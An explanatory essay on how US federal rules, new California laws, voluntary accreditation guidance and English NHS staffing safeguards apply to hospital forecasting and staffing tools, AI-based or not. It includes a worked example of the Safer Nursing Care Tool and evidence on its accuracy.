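Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing regulation (eCFR, 2024) includes a rule on "patient care decision support tools". A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs such as race or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. A copy at CustomsMobile (2024) still contained both duties in February 2026. The US health department, HHS, lets hospitals choose how to identify the risks, and the rule does not require a person to approve each output.

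McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* reports that the regulation defines these tools as anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decision-making. The definition does not mention staffing; the explicit exclusion is in the preamble, the department's published explanation of the rule. National Law Review lists staffing, patient scheduling and administrative tools among the exclusions, but only when they are unrelated to clinical decisions affecting patient care.

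That condition could bring some planning software under the rule. A discharge model that prompts a doctor to send a particular patient home bears on that patient's treatment, even if a bed manager bought it, whereas a forecast that patients will fill 340 beds does not bear on any one patient's treatment. Likewise, a hospital could set a budget with the Japanese model described earlier, which flags loss-making patients, without triggering the rule. But a surgeon who looked at the flag before deciding whether to operate would be using the model in a clinical decision.

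HTI-1, a federal rule on certified patient records software, covers tools that learn relationships from past data and produce a prediction, classification or recommendation to support decisions. Those decisions need not be clinical, so the rule could cover a forecast of inpatient numbers, even one based on ordinary regression.

HTI-1 places duties on software developers, not hospitals. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software has had to give users 31 kinds of information about it, including its intended use, its known limits and how the developer tested it. A nurse manager could use this information to check whether anyone tested the model on hospitals of a similar size. The developer does not have to provide the same information about a model that the hospital built itself. The rule also does not require a person to approve a forecast.

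In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these disclosures as part of a wider cut in certification rules. A hospital that wants the information would be safer asking for it in the purchase contract, along with the model's error at each forecast horizon and the date of its last test.

### California's new laws

On 30 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two relevant bills and vetoed a third. None of the three would have given a nurse manager the right to change a staffing recommendation. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for.

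#### Discipline, but not schedules

From 1 July 2027, SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the output, using evidence such as a supervisor's evaluation or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that this person finds wrong or cannot corroborate. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data behind the decision.

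The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), has no such requirement for schedules. An earlier version counted hours and schedules as employment decisions, according to the June analysis *SB 947* (2026) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The law could still affect nurse scheduling in two ways. First, employers may not use an automated system to break labour or workplace safety law, so a hospital could not blame its software for a schedule that left out legally required breaks. Second, if a system recommended a warning for a nurse who missed a shift that the software had moved, a manager would have to check what happened before issuing the warning. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a union contract can waive the law if the contract provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

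Pressure that stops short of discipline is harder to challenge. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* quotes a union representative who has seen call-centre nurses get lower performance scores for going against software recommendations. Kaiser says people review and oversee the tools in its call centres. A low score is probably not itself a disciplinary decision, so SB 947 might not help a nurse until the employer acts on the score.

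#### Clinical judgement

AB 1979 requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to let licensed professionals exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care of a patient. It covers AI that aids clinical decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the "timing of care" (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026).

Those last three words could cover some planning tools. Software that recommends which six operations to postpone affects when those patients get treatment, so the surgeons would need to be free to disagree with it. The same probably applies to discharge tools, such as the system that The Markup reports Kaiser uses to determine when patients should leave. A forecast that Thursday will be six beds short is not advice about a patient. A nurse manager who wants 23 nurses instead of 22 is also not making a decision about a particular patient's care, so the law offers that manager little protection.

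Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill. They argued that its definition of AI was too broad and could cover widely used tools that other rules already regulate, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

#### The vetoed protection for overrides

AB 2575 would have barred employers from punishing direct patient care workers solely for overriding or relying on clinical software. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software (CalMatters, 2026).

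National Nurses United (2026) supported the bill and named staffing systems and nurse workload assignments among the tools that concerned it. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a licensing body, discussed whether the protection might go too far and shield employees from professional accountability.

Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill partly addressed this by not requiring the commissioner to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital claimed it had punished a nurse for poor care rather than for the override, the commissioner could hardly assess that claim without considering the care.

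The bill would have done little for most planners because it did not cover a finance officer or a nurse manager who provides no direct patient care.

#### An older rule on nurse numbers

California's hospital licensing rules do more to check staffing calculations than either new law. They set minimum staffing, such as one nurse for every two intensive care patients. They also require hospitals to add nurses according to a "patient classification system", which measures how much care patients need. Whether or not the system uses AI, a committee must review its reliability every year, and at least half of the committee's members must be nurses who provide direct care. If the review finds that the system needs adjusting, the hospital must make the changes within 30 days.

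### Voluntary guidance for US hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. The guidance covers operational and administrative tools as well as clinical ones, so it applies to forecasts of beds and nurses. It probably also covers cost forecasts that affect how the hospital provides care.

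Under the guidance, hospitals should set up governance for AI, protect patients' privacy, secure their data, monitor the quality of each tool, report safety problems, assess risk and bias, and train staff. Of these, monitoring matters most for a planning forecast. A hospital would not meet the guidance if nobody had tested its census model since it was installed.

This guidance is voluntary, and it leaves hospitals to decide who may override a forecast. A hospital could have an AI committee and a written policy but still give its nurse managers no power to add a nurse.

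### How English hospitals combine a tool with judgement

*Developing workforce safeguards* (2018), published by NHS Improvement, then a regulator of English hospitals, requires hospital trusts to base their staffing on an evidence-based tool, professional judgement and patient outcomes. Many trusts use the Safer Nursing Care Tool to work out how many nursing posts a ward needs. The tool calculates this from data on recent patients and doesn't use an AI forecast, but hospitals could combine a forecast with professional judgement and patient outcomes in the same way.

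1. For several weeks, usually twice a year, nurses record each patient's level of need once a day.
2. The hospital multiplies the average number of patients at each level by the number of posts the tool allows for each such patient. The allowances include cover for holidays, training and sickness.
3. Senior nurses compare the total with what they know about the ward, such as its layout and how many patients arrive and leave each day.
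4. They look at outcomes, such as falls, pressure sores, complaints and care that nurses did not have time to give.
5. The director of nursing recommends a number of posts to the hospital's board, which reviews staffing at least once a year.

Here is an invented ward, with simplified levels and invented allowances:

| Level of need | Average number of patients | Posts per patient | Posts needed |
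|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Medium | 10 | 1.4 | 14.0 |
| High | 8 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Total | 28 | | 37.6 |

The ward has 36.5 posts. Its manager asks for 39 because half the patients are in single rooms, where a nurse cannot watch several people at once. The records show falls have increased in those rooms, mostly at night. The director therefore has a reason to recommend 39. If falls had been steady and nurses had been finishing their work on time, 36.5 might have been enough.

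The guidance forbids hospitals from changing the tool's allowances. Without this rule, the ward manager could have reached nearly the same number by raising the allowance for high-need patients from 1.7 to 1.9, which gives 39.2 posts, but readers would not have known that the result included a judgement about single rooms. Because the allowances are fixed, the manager has to argue for that judgement openly.

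#### How well does the tool work?

*Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements in acute hospitals* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) compared the tool's results with nurses' reports of whether they had enough staff. The comparison covered 22,364 ward-days across 81 wards.

With 20 days of records, the minimum recommended at the time, the 95% confidence interval averaged 4.1% either side of the estimate. For the invented ward, that is about 1.5 posts, so the average need could be from 36.1 to 39.1. The current 36.5 and the manager's 39 are both within that range. Narrowing the margin to one post would take about 48 days of records if each day were independent, and longer in practice because many patients stay for several days. Griffiths and colleagues found that most wards needed much more than 20 days of records for that precision.

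The tool's recommendations were related to nurses' judgements of staffing. For each hour of registered nursing per patient per day below the tool's recommendation, the odds that nurses reported having enough staff for good care fell by 11%, and the odds that they reported leaving necessary care undone rose by 14%. But the study found no level at which staffing became clearly sufficient, so it does not show that the recommended number is right. Ward staff also supplied both the ratings of patients and the reports on staffing and care, so a stressful day could have affected both.

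Nurses on surgical wards, on wards with more single rooms and on wards with high patient turnover were less likely to report having enough staff, even after the researchers adjusted for the tool's recommendation. Senior nurses know these facts about their wards and the tool does not fully account for them, which supports the requirement for professional judgement. Analysts could also add such facts to the tool's calculation. No study seems to have compared wards staffed by the tool alone with wards where senior nurses could depart from its recommendation, so the benefit of their judgement has not been measured.

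The tool also targets average need, which is too low if a shortage does more harm than a surplus. In *Beyond ratios* (2021), a simulation of English wards, Griffiths and colleagues found that keeping few permanent nurses and relying on temporary ones was poor value, and that wards with more permanent nurses coped better with changes in demand. The New York simulations described earlier supported a low base level, but they assumed that surge nurses were always available.

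### Should planning tools have rules of their own?

Supporters of regulation can point out that a bad staffing forecast may harm more people than a bad prediction about one patient. If a bad forecast leads a ward to schedule five nurses for 24 patients, all 24 may get less care, even though no clinician used the software.

A planning tool can also treat groups of patients unequally without using any facts about them. Suppose a hospital group divides ten surge nurses between two hospitals in proportion to forecast demand. One hospital serves mostly older people and is often full, so its census records leave out patients who never got a bed. Its forecast is therefore too low, and it gets four nurses when it needs six. The hospital group could still break the general ban on discrimination, but the Section 1557 rule on decision support tools would not require it to check the forecast.

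Opponents worry about cost and delay. When Newsom vetoed a broader workplace AI bill in 2025, he objected to notice requirements for "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reports. In a letter published as the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), hospitals opposed AB 2575 on the related ground that AI only assists trained staff and helps them make the most of resources for patient care. This argument is weaker for staffing software if the staff it assists cannot change the plan.

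Delay is a serious objection to requiring approval of every forecast, because surge staffing leaves little time to wait for a signature. A hospital with eight daily forecasts would also spend nearly 490 hours a year on approvals, at ten minutes for each of its 2,920 forecasts. Testing all eight models twice a year, at ten hours per test, would take 160 hours and would be more likely to reveal a model that had gradually become less accurate.

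Regulating only AI could also encourage hospitals to keep using worse methods. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude simple predictions based on averages, so a hospital could avoid any AI rule by going back to a rolling average. A rule about staffing decisions, like the English one, removes that incentive because it applies whether the forecast comes from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a manager's judgement.
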